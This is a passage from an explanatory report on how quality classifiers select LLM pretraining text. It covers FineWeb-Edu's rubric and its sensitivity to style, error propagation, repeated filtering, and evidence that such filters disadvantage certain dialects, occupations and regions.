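The team then trained a small classifier on Llama's scores. An embedding model with 110 million parameters turns each page into a list of numbers that represent its content and style, and the classifier computes a weighted sum of those numbers. Penedo and colleagues ran the classifier on all of FineWeb, rounded the scores to whole numbers, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more. According to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's own account of the project, this removed 92% of the data.

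To test the result, Hugging Face trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. It scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, compared with 33% and 46% for a model trained on unfiltered FineWeb. Hugging Face found that a stricter threshold raised scores further on tests of knowledge and reasoning but significantly lowered them on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. It chose a threshold of 3 as a compromise between the two kinds of test.

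Some of the gain may come from pages that contain the test questions themselves. In an experiment described in *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, researchers hid 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, among 99,965 ordinary web pages and scored everything with four quality classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's. In general, the classifiers that make training most efficient also ranked the hidden questions highest. The classifier behind DCLM-Baseline put every question from MMLU and GSM8K in the top 5%. If a developer kept only that 5%, any copies of those questions already on the web would become about twenty times as common in the corpus. An educational filter is working as intended when it gives exam questions a high score, but this makes higher benchmark scores weaker evidence that a model has improved.

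### The same facts in a different style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how much the score depends on style. They had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, add none, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar NVIDIA classifiers, which use the same embedding model but were trained on labels from other models.

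| Source of the labels | Mean score, original | Mean score, reworded | Pages moved past the threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Mixtral 8x22B (NVIDIA) | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nemotron-4 (NVIDIA) | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives FineWeb-Edu's figure as about 7% rather than 6%. Either figure is large for a filter that rejects most pages. The classifier passed 7.5% of 46,867 test pages, according to the counts in *Text Classification*, a copy of its technical description. If it passed a similar share of the 100,000 originals, rewording them would nearly double the number of pages admitted.

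One of the pages was a customer's review of a chocolate-flavoured tea. The rewritten version has a heading and refers to "a user" instead of "I", but it teaches nothing more than the original. Rewriting raised its score from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, high enough to enter FineWeb-Edu. A blog post inviting readers to write haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79. The score of a lesson on binary code, already 4.17, hardly changed. When the researchers repeated the test on pages from 26 subject areas, the rewritten versions scored higher on average in every area.

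Part of the increase is legitimate, because the rubric rewards coherent writing and some of the rewritten pages are probably easier to learn from. It is also unclear whether Wikipedia's style raised the scores. A language model wrote all the new versions, and the classifiers may give higher scores to the smooth prose such models produce. A control group of pages that Qwen had rewritten in a different style, such as a chatty one, would have helped to settle this, but the study had none.

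According to NVIDIA's software documentation page *classifiers.fineweb edu*, the Mixtral-based classifier learned from the same pages as FineWeb-Edu's. The two classifiers give the original pages almost the same average score, but rewording the pages adds 0.43 points on the Mixtral-based classifier and 0.30 on FineWeb-Edu's. Unless the training details differed, this is probably because Mixtral scored encyclopedic prose higher than Llama did and its classifier learned to do the same.

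Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also looked for the problem in the labels. Three master's students rated each of 100 pages by the same rubric, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a later version of FineWeb-Edu's labelling model. This figure probably overstates how generous Llama is to ordinary pages. The researchers picked pages whose scores changed most after rewording, then balanced the sample so that Llama's rare high scores were as common as its low ones. Some high scores are mistakes, so oversampling any rater's high scores will make that rater look generous.

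A labelling model harms the corpus when it overrates some kinds of page more than others. If it scored every page 0.77 points too high, the developer could compensate by raising the threshold.

### Weak arguments in good prose

Someone could rewrite the story of the sister who gave up coffee to sound like a medical reference work: *Cessation of coffee consumption has been associated with the resolution of recurrent headaches in at least one reported case.* The evidence would still be one person's experience. This invented forum post describes a small blind trial, which is much better evidence that coffee gives the writer headaches: *so my husband swapped my coffee for decaf some weeks and didn't tell me which. ten weeks, kept a diary. headaches every real coffee week, none on decaf.* A filter that responded to style could keep the first text and delete the second.

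Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested only educational filters, so this remains a prediction. It is plausible because the marks for logic in *CuraWeb* closely followed the marks for writing. An argument-quality rubric could tell the labelling model to disregard style, which the FineWeb-Edu rubric doesn't do, though the instruction might not work. A developer could check with a small test, rewording a few thousand arguments in several styles and comparing the scores. If the scores differed between styles, the developer could give every version of an argument the same label and train the classifier on all of them.

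Length is another problem for a filter of arguments, because the embedding model behind all three classifiers can read only 512 tokens, or fewer than 400 words. Unless the developer splits up longer pages, a long essay's score will depend only on its opening, which may state a position without yet giving evidence for it. Other embedding models can read longer passages, but a developer who reused FineWeb-Edu's code unchanged would keep this limit.

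A filter's preferences also carry over to the models trained on its output. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia articles and academic papers, while models trained on unfiltered FineWeb were better at predicting Reddit posts and general web text. The filter also kept proportionally fewer pages on subjects such as law. This may make sense for teaching children, but legal writing contains a lot of careful argument.

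### Removing the worst without finding the best

Even if these filters respond strongly to style, they may improve models by removing the worst text, which a filter can do even if it is poor at recognising the best. Good prose alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. *Gaperon* reports disappointing benchmark results after filtering its own corpus for linguistic quality, although it lists several other possible causes.

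*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* supports this explanation for filters that learn from a set of good examples instead of a rubric. The researchers, mostly at Apple, trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered to different degrees. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. If the filter worked by finding text that resembled the good examples, the models should also have become better at predicting those examples. With most sets of examples, their predictions improved at first and then got worse as the filter became stricter. In two cases, strict filtering made the predictions worse than those of a model trained on the unfiltered web.

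The reason lies in what such a classifier measures. An ideal one would give a document *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*_good(*x*) / (*p*_good(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*))

where *p*_good is how common that kind of document is among the good examples and *p*_web is how common it is on the web. Suppose explanations make up 10% of the good examples and 5% of the web, while worked exercises make up 1% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web. Explanations score 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, and exercises score 0.010/0.011, or 0.91. A strict filter would keep only the exercises, even though the good examples contain ten times as many explanations. It selects whatever is most unlike the ordinary web.

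A classifier of this kind can also learn accidental differences between the good examples and the ordinary web pages they are compared with. The texts in OpenOrca, one set of good examples, are shorter than most web pages, so the classifier learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality. A first attempt to correct this failed. The bias disappeared only when the researchers compared the examples with ordinary web pages of matching length.

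Models trained on text from the middle of one ranking predicted text in the top 5% better than models trained on that top 5% did, possibly because the middle was more varied. The researchers recommend using filters to remove bad text on a large scale rather than to select a tiny "golden" subset.

The formula does not apply directly to a rubric-based filter, which predicts a mark instead of comparing two collections. But the results suggest that an argument filter trained on a collection of model essays might select pages that differ from most of the web in some way other than argument quality. Better benchmark scores would not rule this out, since a filter that removed only spam and broken text could also produce them.

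They are also a reason to filter gently. A filter that deleted only the clearly worst arguments might be more reliable and still provide much of the benefit. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes a gentler filter from IBM that combines several scores and keeps about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 2.73 points higher on average when trained on the filtered corpus than on FineWeb.

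The IBM team also set some thresholds by subject. Pages on science, education, technology and health are harder to read on average, so a single limit on difficulty would have removed too many of them. An argument filter could similarly set separate thresholds for forum posts and encyclopedia articles, which would keep some of the plain-spoken arguments.

### Which errors add up

Errors can enter a rubric-based filter at three points. The rubric may describe something other than what its author wanted, the labelling model may misapply it, and the classifier may mispredict the labelling model's scores. If the errors at each step are unrelated, the correlations multiply. In Ocampo and colleagues' test, Llama-70B's ranking of arguments correlated at 0.473 with the human ranking. If a classifier's scores correlated at 0.8 with Llama's, they would then correlate with the human ranking at 0.8 ×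 0.473, or about 0.38.

In FineWeb-Edu, the last step alone, in which a classifier learns to predict Llama's scores, loses many of Llama's judgements. Penedo and colleagues report an F1 of 82% for the classifier, with Llama's scores as the correct answers. According to the counts in *Text Classification*, Llama gave 4,339 of the test pages a score of 3 or more, and the classifier rejected 1,660 (38%) of these. Of the 3,513 pages the classifier passed, Llama had scored 834 (24%) below 3. These counts give an F1 of 68% for the pages worth keeping. The published figure is probably an average of that and the 97% for pages to be rejected, which are much easier to get right because they are more common.

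Most of the classifier's mistakes were off by one point, but it was poor at recognising the best pages. Of the 125 pages that Llama scored 5, the classifier gave only one a 5 and rejected 18.

A classifier can still be more accurate than the labels it learned from. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) had 15 people apply the FineWeb-Edu rubric to 511 pages, with three ratings per page. At least two of the three ratings matched on 78.5% of pages, compared with 44% expected from random choices among the six scores. The raters needed training to reach this level of agreement. In a pilot without training, some partly misunderstood the task despite having the written rubric, which suggests that a labelling model might misread the rubric too.

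The team then had three large models label pages in 35 languages and trained small classifiers on the labels. On average, the classifiers' scores correlated slightly more strongly with the human ratings than the large models' scores did. Part of the improvement came from using fractional scores instead of whole numbers, and Ali and colleagues credit the rest to a good embedding model.

Averaging probably helps as well. A label can be written as

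label = *q*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) + *e*

where *q* is the page's true quality, *b* is the labelling model's bias towards pages of that kind, and *e* is random error. A classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of labels learns roughly the average label for each kind of page. The random errors largely cancel out in the average, but the bias stays. If the labelling model tends to give encyclopedic prose an extra half point, the classifier will learn the half point as if it were quality. More labels from the same model would not help. The developer needs labels with a different bias, for example from people or from an unrelated model.

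Random error does matter if it enters later, when the classifier decides what to delete. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to produce models that know little about medicine but a lot about related subjects such as biology. They removed medical text from the training data, mostly by filtering tokens instead of whole documents. Their best classifier was wrong about 11% of tokens. To simulate a worse one, they reversed some of its decisions at random. Reversing one in ten raises the error rate to about 19%. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, though further increases mattered less once the error rate was high.

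An argument filter might tolerate more errors than this, because its purpose is usually to make bad arguments rarer. Rathi and Radford wanted the model to learn as little medicine as possible, and a model can learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

They also tested removing everything that looks even slightly medical. This filter catches nearly all of the medical text along with a lot of harmless text, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. But aggressive filtering made the models somewhat worse at everything else. For an argument filter, the harmless text would include many sound arguments, and detectors already flag too many of those.

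In their final experiments, Rathi and Radford trained classifiers on top of a very small language model, labelled new text with them, and used those weak labels to train classifiers on top of a larger model. The new classifiers did better than the ones that had supplied their labels when the task was to label tokens, but consistently worse when it was to label whole documents.

This seems to conflict with Ali and colleagues' results, which also concern whole documents. But Ali and colleagues used labels from models with 24 to 70 billion parameters, while Rathi and Radford used labels from one with 13 million, whose mistakes may have been too regular to cancel out. An argument filter would normally score whole documents, so it would be at a disadvantage unless its labels were good. Scoring tokens would let a developer cut one fallacious sentence out of a useful page, but fallacies are often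 harder to mark than medical terms because they lie in the relation between a premise and a conclusion several sentences later.

### When a filtered model labels the next corpus

A labelling model's own training text may also have been filtered. Hugging Face quotes Meta as saying that Llama 2 helped build the quality classifiers for Llama 3's training text. Llama 3 then labelled the sample for FineWeb-Edu, and other developers now train their models on FineWeb-Edu. Some of Llama 2's preferences may therefore have reached those models through two rounds of filtering.

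One argument for repeating the cycle deliberately is that it can end with a corpus people can inspect, which is easier than inspecting the inside of a model. A developer filters a corpus, trains a model on what remains, has that model filter the corpus again, and so on. If each round only deletes documents, the process must eventually reach a fixed point, because the corpus is finite. At that point, the model would keep every document it was trained on.

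If the filter catches the same share of the remaining bad text in every round, the bad text also shrinks very quickly. The invented mix of 1,000 arguments from the discussion of fallacy detectors contains 100 fallacies. A filter that catches 80% of the remaining fallacies in each round would leave 20 after one round, 4 after two and fewer than 1 after three.

But the same assumption must also apply to the filter's mistakes. With ModernBERT's error rates, three rounds would reduce the 300 scheme-matched arguments to about 21 and the other sound arguments to about 348, so the scheme-matched share of sound arguments would fall from a third to about 6%. The final corpus would contain almost no fallacies, but also very few appeals to real experts.

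The success rate is unlikely to stay constant. The fallacies left after the first round are the ones the filter missed, and a second filter with the same weaknesses will miss them again. If it classified every text exactly as the first did, the process would stop after one round with 20 fallacies still in the corpus. A fixed point shows only that the filter passes everything left in the corpus, which may still include fallacies.

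Some evidence suggests that repeated filtering can help. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* selected the top 20% of a web corpus, used it as the good examples for a second classifier, and trained a model on the top 1% by the second classifier's scores. This model reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the first selection. But the second selection was also much stricter, which could by itself explain the gain.

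A model trained on filtered text can also be a better filter. Rathi and Radford found that a model with 65 million parameters, trained on FineWeb-Edu, recognised medical tokens slightly better than a general-purpose model six times its size. They suspected that FineWeb-Edu's content was the reason, and a later version improved a little more when they added more medical papers to its training text. A model trained on text filtered for argument quality could be worse at recognising fallacies, because it would have seen few of them.

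They also found that models trained without medical text could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but were worse at distinctions within medicine, such as telling neurology from infectious disease. By analogy, a model trained on filtered arguments might easily recognise an appeal to authority but be worse at telling a good one from a bad one, which is already the main weakness of fallacy detectors.

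Whether the cycle corrects or entrenches errors therefore depends mostly on whether new information enters it. Using an unrelated labelling model in each round would help, since its mistakes are less likely to match the previous model's. Returning to the unfiltered web each time would also help, because a sound argument that one filter wrongly deleted could get back in. A fixed set of human ratings, like Ali and colleagues' 511 pages, would show whether the scores were drifting away from people's judgements. But the raters would have to look past style, or their ratings would confirm the bias.

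The cycle could also run through the web without any developer planning it. Hugging Face counted expressions ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", in successive snapshots of Common Crawl. Their frequency was roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply. If quality classifiers score prose written by language models higher, as the rewording experiment may indicate, each new corpus will contain a larger share of such prose than the web does. Later labelling models would learn from that corpus what good writing looks like. Hugging Face saw no sign that the newer snapshots harmed small models, but it measured benchmark scores, which would not show whether style was gradually narrowing.

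## The GPT-3 filter and its successors: whose writing is kept

A quality score that rises when a page sounds like Wikipedia will tend to favour people who already write that way. Researchers have studied this most closely in the filter OpenAI built for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. That filter gave somewhat higher scores to writing from wealthier, better-educated and more urban places. Newer filters also favour some occupations, regions and dialects, though much of the effect seems to come from what people write about. It is much less certain how much these preferences affect models trained on the filtered text.

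### A filter made from examples

OpenAI trained its filter on good examples instead of writing a definition of quality. The examples came from Wikipedia, books, and web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. The filter was a simple classifier that used a page's words and short phrases to estimate the probability that it belonged with these examples. Pages with higher scores were more likely to enter the corpus.

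In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues point out that a fairly narrow group of people writes this material. Women and people from rural areas have long been underrepresented among Wikipedia's editors. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the documents, with British and American news outlets supplying the most.

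The team rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's published description. Their version could tell the good examples from ordinary web pages with 91.7% accuracy.

### School newspapers

To find out whose writing the filter tended to keep, the researchers collected 910,000 articles published in the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools between 2010 and 2019. They chose school newspapers because they needed one kind of text by people from many places. They used each school's location to look up local home values, education levels and the rural share of the population in census data.

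For the 968 schools with usable records, they ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. Each effect was modest, and a school's average score was about one percentage point higher if local home values were twice as high, if the school had four times as many students, or if the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. But these advantages often occur together. The table applies the published coefficients to two invented schools at opposite ends of the range.

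| Difference between the schools | Predicted difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Entirely urban county, not entirely rural | 6.9 points |
| 60% of adults with a degree, not 20% | 2.4 points |
| Median home worth $800,000, not $100,000 | 3.0 points |
| 2,000 students, not 250 | 1.8 points |
| All four together | 14.1 points |

A gap of 14 points would matter in a filter that discards most of its input. However, all the factors in the regression together explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so a school's location predicts its score poorly. Public schools also scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, other things being equal, so the pattern is not simply one of privilege.

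The study also can't show that the filter responds to dialect or class themselves. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, the score depended heavily on subject and length. Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sport 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised the score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. The regression on schools did not adjust for any of these factors. If articles from urban schools were about 70% longer than those from rural schools, length alone could account for the whole urban advantage.

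Developers who want to fix a filter need to know why it removes some people's writing, because they can correct for length far more easily than for dialect. The reason may hardly matter to the people whose writing is removed.

### Other ideas of quality

Gururangan and colleagues also ran the filter on texts that people had already judged in other ways. They found no significant difference in scores between 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning non-fiction and novels, and lower even than fan fiction. The second result is less of a problem than it may seem, since a developer might reasonably want more prose than verse.

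The third test is the most relevant to argument. It used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an exam in English as a foreign language, in which candidates wrote about questions such as whether advertisements make products seem better than they are. The filter's scores correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the question. Essays on advertising scored 67 points higher than essays on the question used for comparison. Essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, a question that tends to draw out personal experiences, were among the lowest. A filter like this would therefore keep poor essays about advertising over good ones about travel.

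The researchers conclude that the filter reflects a language ideology, a sociolinguistic term for a set of beliefs, often unstated, about which ways of using language are good or proper. Choosing Wikipedia, books and popular links as the model of good text was enough to produce a filter that ranked a rural teenager's writing lower, whether or not anyone at OpenAI thought that writing was worth less.

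A developer could reply that the examples were chosen to produce a capable model, and that a training corpus doesn't have to represent everyone equally. Gururangan and colleagues agree that some selection is unavoidable. They also apply the same criticism to their own measures of quality, noting that 84% of Pulitzer Prizes up to 2016 had gone to white authors. They mainly want developers to say what they are selecting for and why.

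The reply also depends on what "capable" means. Developers usually judge a filter by how well the resulting model scores on benchmarks, many of which are academic exams. A model trained on text from a filter that favours educated people's prose may score well partly because educated people also wrote the exams.

### Home inspectors and game developers

School newspapers are an unusual kind of text. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied the web more broadly. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where people and organisations describe themselves, and extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations from it. They then ran the filters on one other page from each site.

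They tested ten filters. Four were classifiers like GPT-3's, each with a different set of good examples. One scored pages by how well a small model trained on Wikipedia could predict them, one applied simple rules about length and repetition, and four identified English. For most filters, the team checked whose pages would remain if a developer kept only the top-scoring tenth, and whose would be lost if the developer removed only the bottom tenth. If a filter's scores were unrelated to group, it would keep or remove about 10% of each group's pages.

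| Good examples used by the classifier | Most kept in the top tenth | Most removed in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages (as for GPT-3) | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Reddit-linked pages only | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
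| Wikipedia only | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

Whose writing a filter favors reflects the examples it was trained on. Reddit's users link to many pages about games and software, and Wikipedia has many articles about classical musicians. The same pattern holds for topics. The GPT-3-style classifier kept 27% of pages from news and media sites and 24% of pages about film, but removed 21% of pages about homes and 18% of pages about cleaning services. Lucy and colleagues compared topic, region, length and type of author in a single regression and found that many topics had stronger effects than the other characteristics, especially on the quality classifiers.

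Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on all five model-based quality filters, but the relationship was small, which weakens the case that the filters are biased by class. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with its pages' scores. The researchers had expected organisations to score higher than individuals because they can pay for editing, but nearly every filter scored individuals higher, even on the same topic. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. Home inspectors' pages may therefore score low mainly because they list services and prices, which Wikipedia rarely does.

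The regional differences have other causes. Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia, and one of the English identifiers was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Topic was part of the reason, since 29% of the East Asian sites belonged to a cluster about equipment and product quality. But for the English identifiers, the gap remained after the researchers controlled for topic. Some of the pages mixed English with another language, and the identifiers sometimes failed to recognize English text full of local names. Language identification can therefore remove a well-argued page before any quality filter scores it.

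### Asking a language model instead

An argument-quality filter would probably rely on a labelling model, so QuRating is a closer comparison than GPT-3's classifier. For *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of texts for writing style, facts, educational value and the expertise a reader needs, and trained a smaller model to predict GPT-3.5's choices. They then used the smaller model to select a tenth of Lucy and colleagues' web pages.

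The differences in whose pages were kept mostly match what each score is meant to measure. Selecting for required expertise kept 22% of pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of those by people who called themselves "mommy". Selecting for facts kept 19% of postdoctoral fellows' pages and 6% of manicurists'. Selecting for educational value kept only 6% of pages by bands. Regions differed less. The largest regional gap was for writing style, where selection kept 12% of pages from Southern Europe and 8% from Eastern Asia.

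Wettig and colleagues describe these rates as slightly more balanced than those of earlier filters. One reason is that they did not simply take the highest-scoring pages. They drew pages at random, with a chance of selection proportional to

exp(*s* / *τ*)

where *s* is the page's score, measured in standard deviations, and *τ* controls how strict the selection is. With *τ* = 2, a page one standard deviation better than another is only about 1.65 times as likely to come up in a draw. When the team took just the top tenth instead, the differences between groups became far larger. A developer who worries about excluding people can therefore reduce the problem without changing the score at all.

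The most important finding for an argument filter is that telling the rater to ignore something did not keep it out of the final scores. The team told GPT-3.5 to ignore the language of a text, but when they scored Wikipedia articles in several languages, the ratings still favoured English. Some of this may be fair, because English articles are often fuller. The tilt may also have come from the smaller model, which was trained on GPT-3.5's choices but was not given the instruction.

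Some pages scored highly for educational value because they were about schools and universities, though they taught nothing. Pages about debating or philosophy could likewise get high argument scores even if they contain no arguments.

### African American Language

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied one variety of English in detail, African American Language (AAL). Many African Americans, though not all, use AAL, which has its own consistent grammar. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. The researchers compared AAL with what they call White Mainstream English, the variety that dominates Wikipedia.

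They searched 12 open corpora with a classifier that estimates which variety a text is written in. It labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as AAL, depending on the corpus. In FineWeb-Edu, which they used as a baseline because of its strict educational filter, the share was 0.0009%, about a thirtieth of that in FineWeb, the corpus it came from.

These counts are rough. Three native speakers of AAL with a background in linguistics checked a sample from C4, a widely used web corpus, and found features of AAL in fewer than half of the texts the classifier had labelled as AAL. The most confident labels were the least reliable, and the speakers confirmed only 23% of them. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of the thirtyfold drop in FineWeb-Edu may therefore come from removing junk.

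The texts that contained AAL often poorly reflected how people speak. The annotators thought that 51% of them were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to have been written by a human at all, and others were marketing in which companies imitated the dialect. About 12% of the AAL documents in C4 shared phrases with hip-hop lyrics. The annotators also judged 28.9% inappropriate for a model to produce and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes, but those two figures are unreliable because the annotators hardly agreed with one another on either question.

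C4's makers had also dropped every page that contained a word from a list of mostly obscene terms. The published counts imply that this removed about 37% of the documents labelled as AAL and about 8% of all documents. It also changed the mix of grammatical features in the remaining text. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", had been the most frequent feature but became much rarer.

The team ran 16 filters on equal numbers of web pages in the two varieties. Thirteen, including the filters for language and toxicity, gave AAL lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as their good examples, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains so little AAL. Six of the 16 relied on large language models for their judgements: FineWeb-Edu's classifier, QuRating's four scores and AskLLM. At least five of these six scored AAL lower.

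Two weaknesses in the comparison make the result less damning than it sounds. The team used only pages that the classifier had labelled with high confidence, which in C4 were the least likely to contain real AAL. A quality filter should give low scores to lists of rappers' names. The AAL pages were also about a third shorter on average, and many quality filters favour long pages.

A second test avoided the first problem by using song lyrics, tweets and transcripts of real conversations. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations higher than both the lyrics and the tweets. This is mildly encouraging, although few such transcripts exist online. But the test did not include matching conversations in White Mainstream English, so it can't measure the penalty for the dialect itself.

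### Filters since then

Few developers still use GPT-3's exact recipe, but the approach remains in use. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers with exam questions, chat data and text derived from Wikipedia as the good examples and random web pages as the bad ones. They assumed that most random web pages are "boilerplate, informal prose, or noise", so informal writing still counts against a page.

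Turki and colleagues also give the most direct answer to the charge of language ideology. They hypothesise that quality can be measured objectively, by a text's information density and logical coherence. If so, a classifier should recognise quality in a language it wasn't trained on. A classifier trained only on Nordic languages ranked French pages almost as a French classifier did, with a correlation of 0.88. A model trained on the pages it selected did slightly better on average than one trained on the French classifier's selection.

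This is good evidence that the score does not depend on one language's vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that the score measures logic, because the good examples have a similar format in every language, and the team concedes that the classifier may have learned that format.

Recent audits have looked mainly at who gets mentioned. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, rebuilt small versions of the GPT-3 filter and ran them on web pages from August 2024. The version that used Reddit-linked pages as examples of good text removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. Filters for toxic language removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The quality filters did not help remove harmful text. The version trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

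They also surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers now disclose less about their filters than a few years ago. Reports on several of the best-known models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention filtering for harmful content. Outsiders can audit open corpora and rebuilt filters but can't check what the leading companies use.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters for harmful content. A list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they do not measure the overall chance of removal. Two linguistics students who read 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of the flagged content. The check was small, but it suggests that such filters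 react more to words than to meaning.

None of these newer audits repeats the school newspaper study with a current filter. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a review from May 2026, still relies on Gururangan and colleagues for the claim that quality filters favour wealthy, educated and urban areas.

### What carries over to argument

Unlike GPT-3's filter, a rubric for argument does not favour pages that resemble Wikipedia, so a well-argued page about travelling in a group should score as well as one about advertising. How much of the topic effect disappears depends on how the developer treats pages that contain no argument, such as a home inspector's list of services. If such pages score zero, the filter will remove tradespeople's writing and keep columnists', much as the older filters did. If the developer exempts them, the filter will act only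 on pages that contain an argument.

The effect of style is harder to remove. Telling the labelling model to ignore spelling, dialect and polish may not be enough, since QuRating's scores were biased towards English despite a similar instruction. But the penalty for nonstandard writing would probably be smaller than in a filter trained on encyclopedia articles.

Even a rater that ignored spelling might treat groups differently, because people also differ in how they argue. Deas and colleagues mention signifying, a rhetorical style in African American Language (AAL) that often makes a point indirectly, through wit and implication. A rubric that expects explicit premises would score such an argument low, even though its audience may understand it completely. AAL also uses several negatives to express a single negation, and a careless rater could mistake this regular grammar for a contradiction.

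Filters could also misjudge arguments from personal experience. GPT-3's filter gave lower scores to opinion pieces that used "I" or "you". Under an argument rubric, a low score would sometimes be more justified, since the story of the sister who gave up coffee is weak evidence whoever tells it. But a tenant who writes that the heating has failed in each of the last three winters has strong evidence about the landlord, and people without access to reports and statistics often have to argue this way. A good rubric would score whether the experience supports the particular conclusion. A small classifier that had only learned to link "I" with low marks could not make that distinction.

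### Does it change the model?

All of this evidence concerns the filtered text rather than the models trained on it. A filter that removes a group's writing does not necessarily produce a model that serves the group badly, because the model may learn enough from the remaining text or from later training. Wettig and colleagues say the effect on models is not well documented, and Stranisci and Hardmeier leave it to future work. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained language models with and without a quality filter and compared how well they serve different social groups.

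The closest evidence for text comes from attempts to make models less toxic. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested several methods, including further training on text selected as non-toxic. The models' predictions worsened more for text in African American English, and for text containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim", than for White-aligned English. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports the same pattern for text by and about marginalised groups, and warns that a model can lose the ability to write about these groups, even positively.

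These studies show that selecting text by a biased score can make a model worse for particular groups. The effect may be smaller for an argument-quality filter, because toxicity classifiers often treat dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of abuse, and an argument score might have a much weaker link with either.

Research on models that learn from images and captions has also measured how filtering affects the trained models. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that a common quality filter, which keeps images that a model scores as matching their captions, favours data associated with Western countries. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compared models trained with and without filters of this kind. If its published figures are error rates, as they appear to be, the filter cut the average error on Western classification tests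 from 20.4% to 19.5% in one setting, but raised the error on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from households around the world, from 61.0% to 67.1%.

*No Filter* (2024) found a similar trade-off when developers kept only images with English captions. Removing that restriction made models slightly less accurate on standard Western tests but significantly better for the rest of the world. The restriction had hurt recognition most for poorer households. A developer who looked only at the standard tests would have thought the filter harmless or helpful. Developers could make the same mistake with an argument filter, since the usual benchmarks contain little dialect and few everyday arguments.

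There is good evidence that a filter leaves traces in what a language model writes. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a classifier to tell which of several web corpora a passage came from. All the corpora came from Common Crawl and had gone through similar processing, yet the classifier did much better than people could. It could also identify which corpus a model had been trained on from the model's output. The corpora differed in format, vocabulary and content, but Mansour and Heckel did not look at social groups. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu were worse at predicting Reddit posts, which also suggests that filtering affects what a model learns to write.

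However, a model may be able to learn a dialect from a small amount of text, much as it can learn medicine from the few passages a filter misses. Keeping everything labelled as AAL also might not help AAL speakers if half of it is imitation. What a group needs from a model may also differ from what its members write. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in White Mainstream English. Those users would still want the chatbot to understand AAL and to judge their arguments in it as it would judge the same arguments in another dialect.

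## Standards of good argument across cultures, and the machine scoring of essays

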